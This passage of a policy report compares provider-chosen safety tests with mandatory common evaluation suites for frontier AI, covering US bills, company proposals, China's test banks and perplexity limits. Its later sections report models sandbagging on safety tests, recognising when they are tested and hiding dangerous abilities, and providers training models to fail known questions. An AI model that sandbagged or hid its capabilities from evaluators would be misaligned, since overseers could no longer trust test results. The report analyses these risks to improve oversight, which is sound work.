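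In each of these Anthropic examples, the evidence that only the provider could gather made the model look less dangerous. That conclusion may well be right, since the faults would hinder an attacker. But a provider that wants to release its model has an interest in finding such faults. Outsiders would also find it much harder to repeat a month of expert interviews or a year of office use than to rerun a virology quiz.

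A company that releases a model's weights can't rely on the model to refuse dangerous requests, because users can train the refusals away. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* describes how OpenAI acted as the attacker before releasing gpt-oss, training the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. A standard test of the version OpenAI planned to release couldn't have shown what further training might add. The gpt-oss models were strong on long written questions and on practical know-how that textbooks leave out, but they remained far below human experts on some other biology tasks.

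OpenAI left out self-improvement, the third risk it tracks, because it judged that the model was far from the High level and that a little extra training was unlikely to change this. Someone who knows how the model was built is well placed to judge this, but a reader has to take it on trust.

Providers can also create tests that outsiders would struggle to build. For its two tests of biological design, Anthropic used unpublished data from Dyno, so no model could have seen the answers in training. However, a partner did much of the inventing, as with other tests in Anthropic's set. SecureBio, the consultancy Deloitte and the research company Signature Science helped develop the virus tasks, and Frontier Design Group ran the crop exercise. A government with enough money could hire such organisations too, and the AI Office has already involved SecureBio in its own biology tests.

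A provider's speed is harder for a public body to match. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, seven weeks apart. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for testing most risks, which is more than half of that interval. A provider can start testing early versions during training, as Anthropic does. It can also skip the most expensive work, such as uplift trials, for models that do not advance the frontier, since the results would probably not change its assessment. An outside tester who had to run the full set of tests on every model would need a large staff or cause delays.

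Providers that choose their own tests may not develop new ones quickly enough. In its *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, MCNAIR notes that the newest automated test for CB-2 that it knew of was the RNA task, which Anthropic had introduced in May 2026. In the few months since, Anthropic had released several more capable models, and Mythos 5.1 was already performing like the best people in the field. MCNAIR wants the company to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, run larger exercises with human participants, and have independent organisations assess the risk.

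## Who has proposed mandatory common evaluations, and what would they require?

MCNAIR can urge Anthropic to develop new biology tests, but no American law requires a provider to develop them or to take a test someone else wrote. The federal government tests frontier models only when the companies agree, so the binding rules on catastrophic risk come from the states.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest providers to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and what thresholds they use. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Neither law prescribes any tests. A provider violates SB 53 if it ignores its own framework, but SB 53 sets no minimum for how demanding the framework's tests must be.

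### Mandatory testing and common tests

A law can make testing mandatory without making the tests common. If Congress only required every provider to test for offensive cyber ability, Evaluators A and B would both comply and still reach opposite conclusions. If Congress assigned the testing to a government agency, providers could no longer choose the test, but the agency could run A's test on one company's model and B's on another's. Common tests would have to use the same tasks and settings for every model the law covers.

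A common test also needs a pass mark if it is to determine whether a model can be sold. Without one, the public might learn that one model took over a network in 30% of attempts and another in 60%, but developers could still sell both.

Most American proposals from 2025 and 2026 would make some kind of testing mandatory. Very few would require every provider to take the same tests, and none includes a pass mark.

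### What Congress was considering in late 2026

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), the bill would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). Large providers would have to publish and follow a framework that includes thresholds for catastrophic risk, and an under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for these frameworks. The largest providers would also have to hire licensed "independent verification organizations". The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the sponsors.

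The licensed organisations would audit how a company governs, monitors and reduces its risks, which they could do without testing the model. The under secretary's minimum requirements could eventually include specific tests, but Restrepo mentions none. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee.

Senate negotiators discussed going further. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported on 11 September that they wanted to legally require providers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. They also wanted the government to be able to block the release of certain models. Companies could challenge such a decision in federal court.

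The senators' main dispute was over who would run the safety tests, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, wanted any agreement to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, and Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of the month.

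On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed the voluntary accord mentioned earlier. Each company is to set up "robust internal controls", work with an independent external auditor to assess whether they work, and form a board committee to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". It leaves open the possibility of making these steps law later, but even then the companies would choose the tests.

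Two weeks before the signing, Trump had dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax, and House Speaker Mike Johnson had warned Congress not to "smother American innovation" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Congress does not appear to have passed any of the bills since.

### Government tests without a pass mark

Of the bills before Congress, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would give providers the least say in choosing tests. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. A year later they pressed for a vote, arguing in a letter quoted by Solender that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough."

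The bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme. The department runs the national laboratories that design America's nuclear weapons, so it already has staff and buildings for secret work. Anyone using more than 10²⁶ operations to develop a model would have to take part and, if the department asked, hand over the model's weights, code and training data. A developer that refused could not release the model, even as a free download, and would pay at least $1 million for each day of the violation.

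The department would offer "standardized and classified testing". The bill names no tasks, but it would require attempts to get around a model's safeguards to match or exceed those the department expects in the real world. The red teams would need expertise comparable to that of sophisticated attackers. Where feasible, outside organisations would also run assessments, and some tests would be blind.

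After the tests, the developer would receive a report on the risks the department found. The department would also recommend ways to contain them, but the bill does not oblige developers to follow the recommendations. Release depends on taking part, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that did badly on every test.

Hawley and Blumenthal plan to collect evidence first and set limits later. Within 360 days of the law's passage, the department would have to send Congress a proposal for permanent oversight, including recommended standards, certification and licensing. The programme itself would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. This order makes sense when nobody has agreed on thresholds, but if tests in the first year showed that a model could help a novice make a weapon, the bill would give the department no power to stop the model's release.

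The department would also have to decide what to test for, because the bill's list of dangers is very broad. It includes "a significant erosion" of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets, which no test of a single model could measure before release. Its definition of loss of control covers any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which would include a coding assistant that ignored one line of a user's request. The officials who turned this list into tasks would make most of the decisions in the specification.

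### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has made the proposal closest to a mandatory common suite of evaluations. He published it as *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July 2026, and Axios reported it the same day in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. Hassabis wants the US to create a Frontier AI Standards Body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

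The body would write the assessment protocols. It would test models itself and work with federal agencies and the national laboratories in areas that affect national security. Providers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the protocol had proved "effective and robust", all frontier models, including foreign and open-weight ones, would have to pass it before deployment in the US.

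The full 30 days would be barely enough for a serious evaluation, since the EU's Code suggests 20 business days, or about four weeks, for testing most risks. But "up to 30 days" sets no minimum, so a provider could hand over a model much later during the voluntary phase. Hassabis doesn't say how long the body would have once the tests became compulsory.

He proposes that the body update its evaluations regularly, "perhaps quarterly to start", and replace benchmarks that models have mastered. It would first develop tests in consultation with the leading companies, then build the expertise to write its own "held-out" tests, which providers could not see in advance. With quarterly updates, models released three months apart could get different tests, so results would be most comparable among models released in the same quarter. The body could make results more comparable across quarters by keeping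 some old tasks in each new version.

Benchmarks would also determine which models the system covered. A model would count as frontier-class if it scored above certain thresholds on a set of general benchmarks. Providers normally want high scores on such benchmarks to attract customers, so they would have little reason to hide a model's ability on them. The rule would work less well for a specialised model, such as one that designs proteins, which might score poorly on general tasks and still be dangerous.

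Hassabis names cybersecurity, biological threats, attempts to bypass safety guardrails, and signs of deception as areas for testing. He does not describe any task or suggest a pass mark. The body he proposes could become stricter if the danger grew, and could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

### Anthropic's framework for Congress

Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* on 10 June. In an essay released with it, chief executive Dario Amodei compared AI to cars, aircraft and medicines, and called for "more serious and binding regulation", as Quartz reports. Manufacturers in those industries do much of their own testing but must meet binding requirements set by others. The framework leaves more to AI companies than the comparison suggests.

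Providers would have to test their models for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would design and run these tests themselves. They would also have to publish a safety framework, a system card for each significantly more capable model and, at least every six months, a report on the overall risk from their models. Anthropic already publishes system cards and risk reports and has had an outside organisation review its work, so it would have to change less than a company that publishes little.

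Within six months of the law's passage, each provider would also have to engage an independent evaluator regularly. The evaluator would examine the most capable models, read the unredacted reports and publish its own view of the risk. Anthropic wants few restrictions on what evaluators may publish, beyond protecting confidential information. An evaluator could therefore tell the public that a provider had chosen an easy test, but the framework does not require the provider to replace it.

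The framework addresses the risk that providers will hire the most lenient evaluator. A public agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to providers at random. In the earlier example of three evaluators who detect 95%, 85% and 60% of dangerous models, 120 of the 300 dangerous models pass if every provider hires the weakest evaluator. Random assignment among all three would raise average detection to 80%, so 60 would pass. If the agency also excluded the weakest evaluator, average detection would be 90% and 30 would pass. This could reduce the effect of a provider's choice of evaluator without requiring a common test, but the agency would need a reliable way to rate the evaluators.

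Anthropic believes that governments should eventually have some way to block or deter the release of dangerous models, and offers options instead of a single plan. In one, an agency could act in four situations:

- the provider has not completed and published the required reports and evaluations
- the evaluator was unqualified or had an interest in the result
- the evaluator had too little time or access
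- the provider's or the evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards on.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

To prevent overreach, lawmakers could forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of risk. The agency could then do nothing about a model its scientists believed was dangerous if the provider and a qualified evaluator, with enough time and access, believed it was not. The choice of evaluator would matter almost as much as the choice of test, because the evaluator's conclusion might determine whether the government could intervene.

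### OpenAI's blueprint and its critics

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published about a week before Anthropic's framework, gives the government a larger role in testing than Anthropic's does, but a smaller role in decisions. Providers would evaluate their own models for severe risks. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would also need a CAISI evaluation before public release.

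CAISI would assess the model's capabilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk. It could recommend changes but could not approve or block the release. The provider would publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the provider could release the model without penalty.

Khan (2026) goes through the blueprint provision by provision in a critique from the Institute for Security and Technology, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. She argues that without the power to withhold permission, CAISI would in practice be a well-funded government red team whose findings the provider had to disclose. A provider that disagreed with a warning could still release the model, at the risk of damage to its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit. Khan points out that liability after a biological attack wouldn't undo the attack.

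The deadline makes this worse. Khan observes that if CAISI were too busy to test a model in time, the model would be released untested, so the requirement would be weakest when CAISI had the most work. She suggests giving CAISI a limited extension in such cases.

By a rough calculation, CAISI could easily fall behind. Khan estimates that there are about five frontier companies. If each released a model that needed evaluation every seven weeks, as Anthropic did in the autumn of 2026, CAISI would receive about 37 models a year. At four weeks per model, that would keep three teams busy all year, and biology, cybersecurity and loss of control each require different specialists. Releases also tend to cluster, as they did that autumn. OpenAI proposes thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation, which would reduce the load, but whoever writes the specification would also have to choose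 those thresholds.

OpenAI wants CAISI to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. There is no agreed way to measure this, and CAISI would develop one with providers and other experts, partly from measurements that the providers supplied. Of Khan's objections, the most important for the choice of tests is that whoever defines this benchmark also defines what counts as dangerous, whatever the law says about who is in charge. She accepts that CAISI needs the companies' knowledge, and proposes that it publish its methods, have them independently validated and keep the final say over the text.

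OpenAI also wants the federal rules to override state laws on the same risks. If Congress did this before CAISI had working tests, SB 53 could stop applying to providers before anything effective replaced it. Khan considers this the main practical danger of the plan. The danger became harder to dismiss in the autumn, when the renamed centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing research.

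A serious argument for denying CAISI a veto is that a single official who could stop any release would be an obvious target for political pressure. Khan calls the wish to avoid this legitimate. Even without a veto, the blueprint would give companies an incentive to have their frontier systems evaluated, because federal agencies could not use systems that had not gone through a recognised evaluation. But the blueprint attaches no similar penalty to a bad result.

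OpenAI argues in a later statement, *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, that federal testing should help prevent harm before it occurs. Under the June blueprint, testing would do so only if the provider chose to act on what CAISI found.

### The four proposals compared

| | Risk Evaluation Act | Hassabis | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the tests? | Energy Department | Standards Body, at first in consultation with providers | Provider, with an outside evaluator making its own assessment | Provider for its own tests, CAISI for the official one |
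| Who runs them? | Energy Department, with third parties where feasible | Standards Body, federal agencies and national laboratories | Provider, then an independent evaluator | Provider, then CAISI |
| Which models? | More than 10²⁶ operations | Models above set scores on general benchmarks | More than 10²⁵ operations, from companies above a certain size | The "most capable" models, with no figure |
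| Who sets the threshold? | Nobody at first; the department advises Congress | Standards Body | No common threshold; provider and evaluator judge whether risk is "significant" | No pass mark |
| What does a bad result lead to? | A report and recommendations | No release in the US, once the tests are mandatory | Possible fines or a ban on further releases | Publication of the result and the provider's response |
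| How far are the tests described? | Risks and general methods | Risks and an update schedule | Risks and reporting duties | Risks, some without an agreed way to measure them |

Only Hassabis's plan would both have a single body write the tests and make passing them mandatory. The Energy Department and CAISI could each choose to run the same tests on every model, but neither the bill nor the blueprint specifies the tasks. Anthropic's framework is most similar to the EU's Code, since both leave testing to the provider and add an outside check.

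Because their limits on computing power differ, the proposals would cover different models. By a common approximation, training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token of training text. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would need 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above Anthropic's limit and below the Senate bill's.

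Anthropic's size test covers companies that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up below both figures could train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations without falling under Anthropic's rules, but the Senate bill would cover it. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later. Under the Senate bill, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if a further joint resolution became law.

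None of the four proposals specifies a token budget, a number of attempts or a human baseline. Their drafters may be right to keep such details out of a law, because AISI's results on cyber ranges show how quickly a reasonable token budget becomes too small. But without those details, Evaluators A and B could not use any of the proposals to settle their disagreement. The body that later wrote the procedures would decide it, and only Hassabis explains how that body would keep the procedures up to date.

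### China's test banks

China already has official testing requirements with numerical pass marks for companies that offer generative AI services to the public. Its cybersecurity standards committee published them in February 2024 in a document called TC260-003. A national standard based on that document, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, but companies have used these requirements in the security assessments they file with the authorities before offering a service.

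Under the 2024 text, a provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks. It must then test its model on a random sample of at least 1,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The provider must also build two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. In samples of at least 300 questions from each, the model must refuse at least 95% of the first kind and no more than 5% of the second. The 5% limit prevents a provider from passing with a model that refuses everything.

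The state sets the size of the tests and the pass marks, while the provider writes the questions. Two companies could therefore both report 90% even if one wrote much harder questions. Hassabis would instead have his Standards Body both write the questions and set the pass mark.

Testing on a random sample also means a model could pass by luck. Suppose a bank contains 2,000 questions and a model reliably gives acceptable answers to 89% of them, just below the pass mark. On a random sample of 1,000, the model would pass about 9% of the time. A provider that secretly drew six samples would have about a 42% chance of at least one pass. A regulator could prevent this by drawing the sample itself or by testing the model on every question in the bank.

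The Chinese standard mainly concerns content. Its list of risks begins with material that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to subvert the state, and continues with discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights and inaccurate answers in sensitive services. The pass rates measure whether a model's answers are acceptable. They don't measure how much the model could help an attacker who had removed its safeguards, which is what a dangerous-capability evaluation is meant to test.

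The standard shows that a government can write numerical test requirements and get many companies to apply them. Doing this is easier for content than for weapons or hacking, because a reviewer can read an answer and decide whether it breaks a rule. To test whether a model can take over a network, an evaluator has to build a network for the test.

### One number for every model

In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which would avoid most of these choices. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, called on providers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Next Web, the suggestion to use perplexity as the yardstick came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

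To calculate it, an evaluator gives the model a passage one token at a time and records the probability p that the model assigned to each token that actually came next. For a passage of N tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing each time among eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity has generally fallen as language models have grown more capable.

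The test is attractive because it has very few settings. The evaluator needs no sandbox, tools, human graders or repeated attempts, and can run it on any model whose probabilities are available. Using fresh text would reduce the risk that the model had seen the answers in training.

Even so, providers would have to agree on how to calculate the score and which text to use. Models divide text into tokens differently, which changes their perplexity. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, and each needs 500 bits to encode it. If one model divides the passage into 250 tokens, it uses 2 bits per token and its perplexity is 2², or 4. If the other divides it into 200 tokens, it uses 2.5 bits per token and its perplexity is about 5.7. Evaluators can avoid this difference by dividing the total bits by the number of characters instead. The choice of text also matters, because a model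 trained mainly on computer code would look weak on novels.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. Perplexity is also easy to game. A provider could worsen a model's perplexity by making its stated probabilities less confident, without changing which word it ranks first.

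Kaplan also warned that the limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. This training can make a model much better at writing software or breaking into computers without improving its prediction of ordinary text. A provider close to the limit could therefore keep improving those abilities with little change in its model's score.

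Perplexity was proposed as a way to pace AI development in general, and it would be a poor substitute for a dangerous-capability evaluation because two models with the same score could differ greatly in how well they plan a virus experiment. It could still help to decide which models need closer testing, as the limits on training operations do now. Unlike a count of operations, it would register an improvement that came from a better training method instead of a larger computer.

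### International calls

Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, so each company can still decide when outside testing is appropriate and what the tests should contain. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

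Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. That would require agreement among governments that currently want different things from testing. Hassabis expects the US to move first and hopes its standards body will become the starting point for shared international standards. OpenAI's blueprint instead gives a role to the existing network of testing institutes, which could develop shared methods and help governments check whether companies apply the agreed safeguards. Both plans depend heavily on the US government, because most of the companies whose models would be tested are American.

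## Would a mandatory common suite work better than provider-chosen tests?

If governments agreed on an international framework, they would still have to decide whether to require the same tests for every model. A common suite could make results comparable and would stop providers from picking easy tests. It could also hold careless companies to a minimum standard and save small companies money. But a badly designed suite could fail on each of these points.

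### Comparable results

Published scores are hard to compare even on ordinary benchmarks. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a public collection of evaluation results from many organisations. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric in the collection, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or maximum answer length. Three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on a mathematics test ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, one organisation scored Llama 3.2 at 20.9% and another at 61.8%.

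Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so an ambiguous label may explain part of that gap. Gaps that large also seem rare. At least two organisations had tested 166 of the models listed for MMLU-Pro, and the project flagged only six entries for diverging scores. Dangerous-capability evaluations are probably less consistent, because providers choose different tasks as well as different settings.

A common suite run by one evaluator would remove most of these differences. It would not elicit every model's capabilities equally well, though, because a standard agent suits some models better than others. The evaluator could therefore report two scores, one with the standard agent and one with the best agent anyone could build within a fixed budget. If a model scored 30% on the first and 70% on the second, the regulator would use 70% to judge danger and 30% to track progress over time. This would roughly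 double the work, and the second score would still depend on the evaluator's skill.

### Less room to pick an easy test

A common suite would prevent providers from choosing test conditions that they expect to produce a low score, such as a well-defended network, a small token budget or a single attempt. But if the suite had a blind spot, it would miss the same dangerous capabilities in every provider's model.

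Suppose five providers each have a model with the same dangerous ability, and any one test has a 20% chance of missing it. If all five models take the same test, there is a 20% chance that all of them pass. If each provider uses a different test and the misses are independent, the chance that all five pass falls to 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%.

A single dangerous model on the market may be enough to cause a catastrophe, which weakens this argument for a variety of tests. With five different tests, the chance that at least one dangerous model passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, compared with 20% for the common test. Variety therefore helps only if a bad result at one company leads the others to recheck their models, which requires companies to share such results quickly. The calculation also assumes that providers choose tests as good as the common one. If they prefer lenient tests, the chance is higher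 than 67%.

Moving the choice to a public body also gives companies a reason to lobby that body. Hassabis's standards body would get most of its money from industry and write its first tests in consultation with the leading companies. Outsiders could watch one such process more easily than a dozen private ones, but only if the body explained its choices instead of keeping its methods secret, as the White House did with its framework.

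### A minimum for careless providers

Letting providers choose works best when they want to find out what is wrong with their models. A careless provider will do the least testing it can defend. The EU's Code requires tests that are at least state of the art, but the AI Office would have to show that a particular test fell short. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) argues that evidence-based policy needs scientific consensus as well as rigorous evidence. Where experts have not agreed on what makes a good test, a careless provider can find an expert who will defend a weak one. Under a common suite, the regulator would only have to show that the provider had not run the required test, or that its model had failed it.

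Critics reply that companies may do no more testing than a mandatory suite requires. Once a model has passed the official test, employees who want another month of red-teaming will find it harder to persuade their managers, and a company's lawyers can point to the pass after an accident. Under mandatory emissions tests, European car makers improved their official figures much more than their emissions on the road.

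Lawmakers could make passing the suite necessary but not sufficient, and keep a general duty to look for other dangers. Somebody would still have to enforce that duty, and the regulator would face the same argument about what counts as adequate testing. The suite would at least limit that argument to dangers it doesn't cover.

A careless provider could run a good test badly, for instance with broken tools that make the model look harmless. A mandatory suite would therefore provide little assurance unless someone other than the provider ran the tests or had full access to the logs.

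### The cost for small providers

Writing tests is expensive, and providers that write their own repeat much of the same work. The AI Office's contracts for new tests are worth €9.08 million. If 15 providers shared that sum equally, each would pay about €600,000 for tests covering all four of the Code's mandatory risks. A small company could hardly hire its own virologists, network engineers and manipulation experts for that amount.

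But running the tests can cost more than writing them. If the suite included an uplift study for every release, a large company could afford it, but a small one might have to give up. Large companies would then have a reason to support demanding tests, because the tests would keep out competitors.

A regulator could avoid this by requiring expensive tests only when cheap ones give cause for concern. Experts from the AI Office and other institutions argue in *Science* that an evaluation should be suitable and necessary for its purpose, and that its burden should be in balance with its effectiveness. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), a monthly newsletter by researchers in the field, summarises their argument. But the cheap tests would save little money if every new frontier model scored high enough to require the expensive ones, and the best models already outscore human experts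 on the Virology Capabilities Test. The savings would go mainly to companies whose models are some way behind the best.

### Tests that models outgrow

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) gives an idea of how quickly a fixed suite could become outdated. METR measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks, mostly in software, that a model completes half the time. This length was about an hour in March 2025 and had reached up to 27 hours, on new, harder tasks, by November 2026. METR estimates that it doubles about every 3.6 months.

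At that pace, the length would grow about 1.8-fold in three months, tenfold in a year and a hundredfold in two years. Hassabis suggests updating tests quarterly at first, which might be often enough. The EU reviews its Code at least every two years, so naming tests in the Code itself would be a mistake unless the AI Office could change them between reviews.

Older tests have the same problem. A study of 60 benchmarks, summarised by AI Evaluation Digest, classed half as saturated, meaning that models score so high that the test hardly separates them any more. The main causes were age and a small number of questions. Keeping the questions private gave no robust protection. A secret test may therefore become saturated about as fast as a public one, and cyber evaluations, which typically use a small set of difficult tasks, may be especially vulnerable.

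A high score on a dangerous-capability evaluation is a warning, so a test that has become too easy would flag every new model rather than let dangerous ones through. The regulator would then have to block them all, write a harder test or raise the maximum score it allows. Raising the maximum means accepting more risk, and companies with finished models would press for a quick decision.

Provider-chosen tests become outdated as quickly as mandatory ones, as Anthropic's biology tests have. A provider can replace a test within weeks, without a consultation or a vote. But it also decides whether the new test is as demanding as the old one, and it may delay the replacement.

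### Questions that leak

In a preprint described in AI Evaluation Digest, Spiesberger and colleagues confirm that contamination is widespread. Even when the exact test questions are absent, training data can contain tasks of the same kind, some of them nearly identical. OpenAI no longer regards SWE-bench Verified, once a standard programming test, as a reliable measure of the best models, because many of its tasks have flaws and models are increasingly likely to have been trained on them.

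If a common suite were published, a provider could easily train its model to fail the questions on purpose. Keeping the suite secret would make this harder.

Provider-chosen tests can also end up in the training data, because the company that trains the model also holds the test. It could keep its testers apart from the people who prepare the training data, but outsiders would have to take its word that it had. A secret government test is better protected than a provider's own, and a published common suite is probably less protected than either.

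### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave differently in the test. According to AI Evaluation Digest, Bengio and colleagues' 2026 safety report cites evidence that some models have begun to deliberately underperform in safety tests, which evaluators call sandbagging.

As an invented example, suppose a test would detect 95% of dangerous models if none of them recognised it. If dangerous models recognise the test 40% of the time and hide their ability whenever they do, detection falls to 0.95 × 0.6, or 57%. Repeating the test would not help if a model recognised every version of it. Nobody yet has a reliable way to measure how often models hide an ability, because a model that hides it well looks just like one that lacks it.

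A common suite could make it easier for models to recognize that they are being tested, because its tasks would share a format and papers about them would end up in later models' training data. Providers have an advantage here because they can build tests from real use. OpenAI has shown that replaying recorded conversations and letting the model write the next turn can often replace a simulated environment, according to AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026). Such a test should be harder for a model to distinguish from real use. But the method shows how a model behaves with ordinary users, which is useful for assessing loss of control and much less useful for finding out what a determined attacker could get from the model.

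Outside evaluators can also look for hidden ability by giving the model extra training or examining its internal workings. Both methods require deep access to the model, no matter who wrote the test.

### Dangers missing from the list

A fixed list of tests covers only the dangers its designers thought of, and assembling one from existing benchmarks would not be enough. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks according to the EU's list of risky model capabilities and tendencies. They found no questions that tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own.

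The study covered popular benchmarks, not the private tests that companies and institutes run, so it doesn't show that nobody was testing for loss of control. By June 2026 the Inspect catalogue listed six tests of scheming. But a regulator that built a suite from the best-known public tests would have many questions about ordinary mistakes and almost none about loss of control, one of the Code's four mandatory risks, so it would have to commission tests for that risk.

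Even in areas with plenty of benchmarks, a mandatory suite would need to separate the good ones from the bad. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scored 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria and found that most did not report statistical significance or make their results easy to repeat. Duplicate questions are another problem, because a model that knows the answer gets credit for it twice. Google DeepMind researchers found about 740 near-copies in MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, including 78 questions that appear under both "clinical knowledge" and "college medicine".

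NTI, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, has set up a working group to assess published methods for evaluating AI models in biology (NTI 2026). The group will examine whether tasks measure the intended abilities, whether scores are consistent across repeated runs and graders, and whether benchmarks still distinguish between models as the models improve. A regulator would need that information before making a biology test compulsory. The group will not exchange non-public test content because of security concerns, so someone else would have to examine the secret tests that matter most.

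Provider-chosen tests can also miss a danger, but it is unlikely that every provider's tests will miss the same one. Under either arrangement, the best way to catch what the tests miss is open-ended testing, such as the expert red-teaming that exposed Mythos 5.1's faults.

| Problem | Common suite | Provider-chosen tests |
|---|---|---|
| Models outgrow the test | A public body has to replace it under time pressure | The provider can replace it quickly, but may make it easier |
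| Questions leak | Serious if published, less so if secret | The company that trains the model holds the questions |
| Models recognise the test | A familiar format makes this easier | Also a problem, though real conversations can make tests more realistic |
| The test misses a danger | All models go untested for it | Some providers may still find it |

### What evaluators already agree on

A common suite would be easier to write if evaluators already agreed on good practice. The Evals-Consensus initiative tried to find out whether they do with a Delphi survey, in which experts rate a list of statements, see how the group rated them and then rate them again. The organisers published their protocol in advance and sought people from academia, industry, policy, governance and professional evaluation. A systematic literature review, published with *Evaluation Cards*, supplied items for the survey.

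Evals-Consensus published its first guidance in June 2026. According to AI Evaluation Digest, the guidance recommends shared practices for building, documenting, maintaining and using evaluations, and for reporting their results. Individuals and organisations from several sectors signed an accompanying statement. The signatories are a wider group than the International Network, whose members are all governments, and they reached a similar kind of agreement on method.

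A Delphi survey is designed to find statements that most participants can accept, so its guidance will tend to leave out whatever divides them. A provider could support every recommendation on documentation and still refuse to let someone else choose its cyber test. Still, the result suggests that a regulator could require common reporting now without much resistance. Common reporting alone would let readers see the choices that separated Evaluators A and B.

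### A common core with tailored tests

A rule could combine the two approaches by requiring a small set of common tests and leaving the rest to the provider. In cybersecurity, the common tests could include a weakly defended network and a guarded one, each run with a small and a large token budget. Evaluators A and B would then have produced the same four scores for what the model did, and could have limited their disagreement to which attacker mattered most.

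The tailored tests would depend on the product. A RAND preprint summarised by AI Evaluation Digest recommends testing open-weight models without safeguards and measuring how much extra training can increase a dangerous ability. A company that offers its model only through its own service could put that effort into testing its safeguards.

The core would also help a regulator check the tailored tests. If a model did well on the common cyber tasks but showed little ability on the provider's own tests, the regulator would know to ask about the discrepancy. It could not make this comparison for dangers outside the core.

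The mandatory core can't be very small. On 40 tasks of similar difficulty, the score of a model that succeeds half the time has a standard error of about eight percentage points, so the test could not reliably distinguish a model at 45% from one at 55%. With 400 tasks the standard error falls to 2.5 points, but agent tasks are expensive to build. A regulator with a small budget should set its pass mark well away from the scores it expects, or accept that some decisions near the pass mark will depend on luck.

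### Secret tests that rotate

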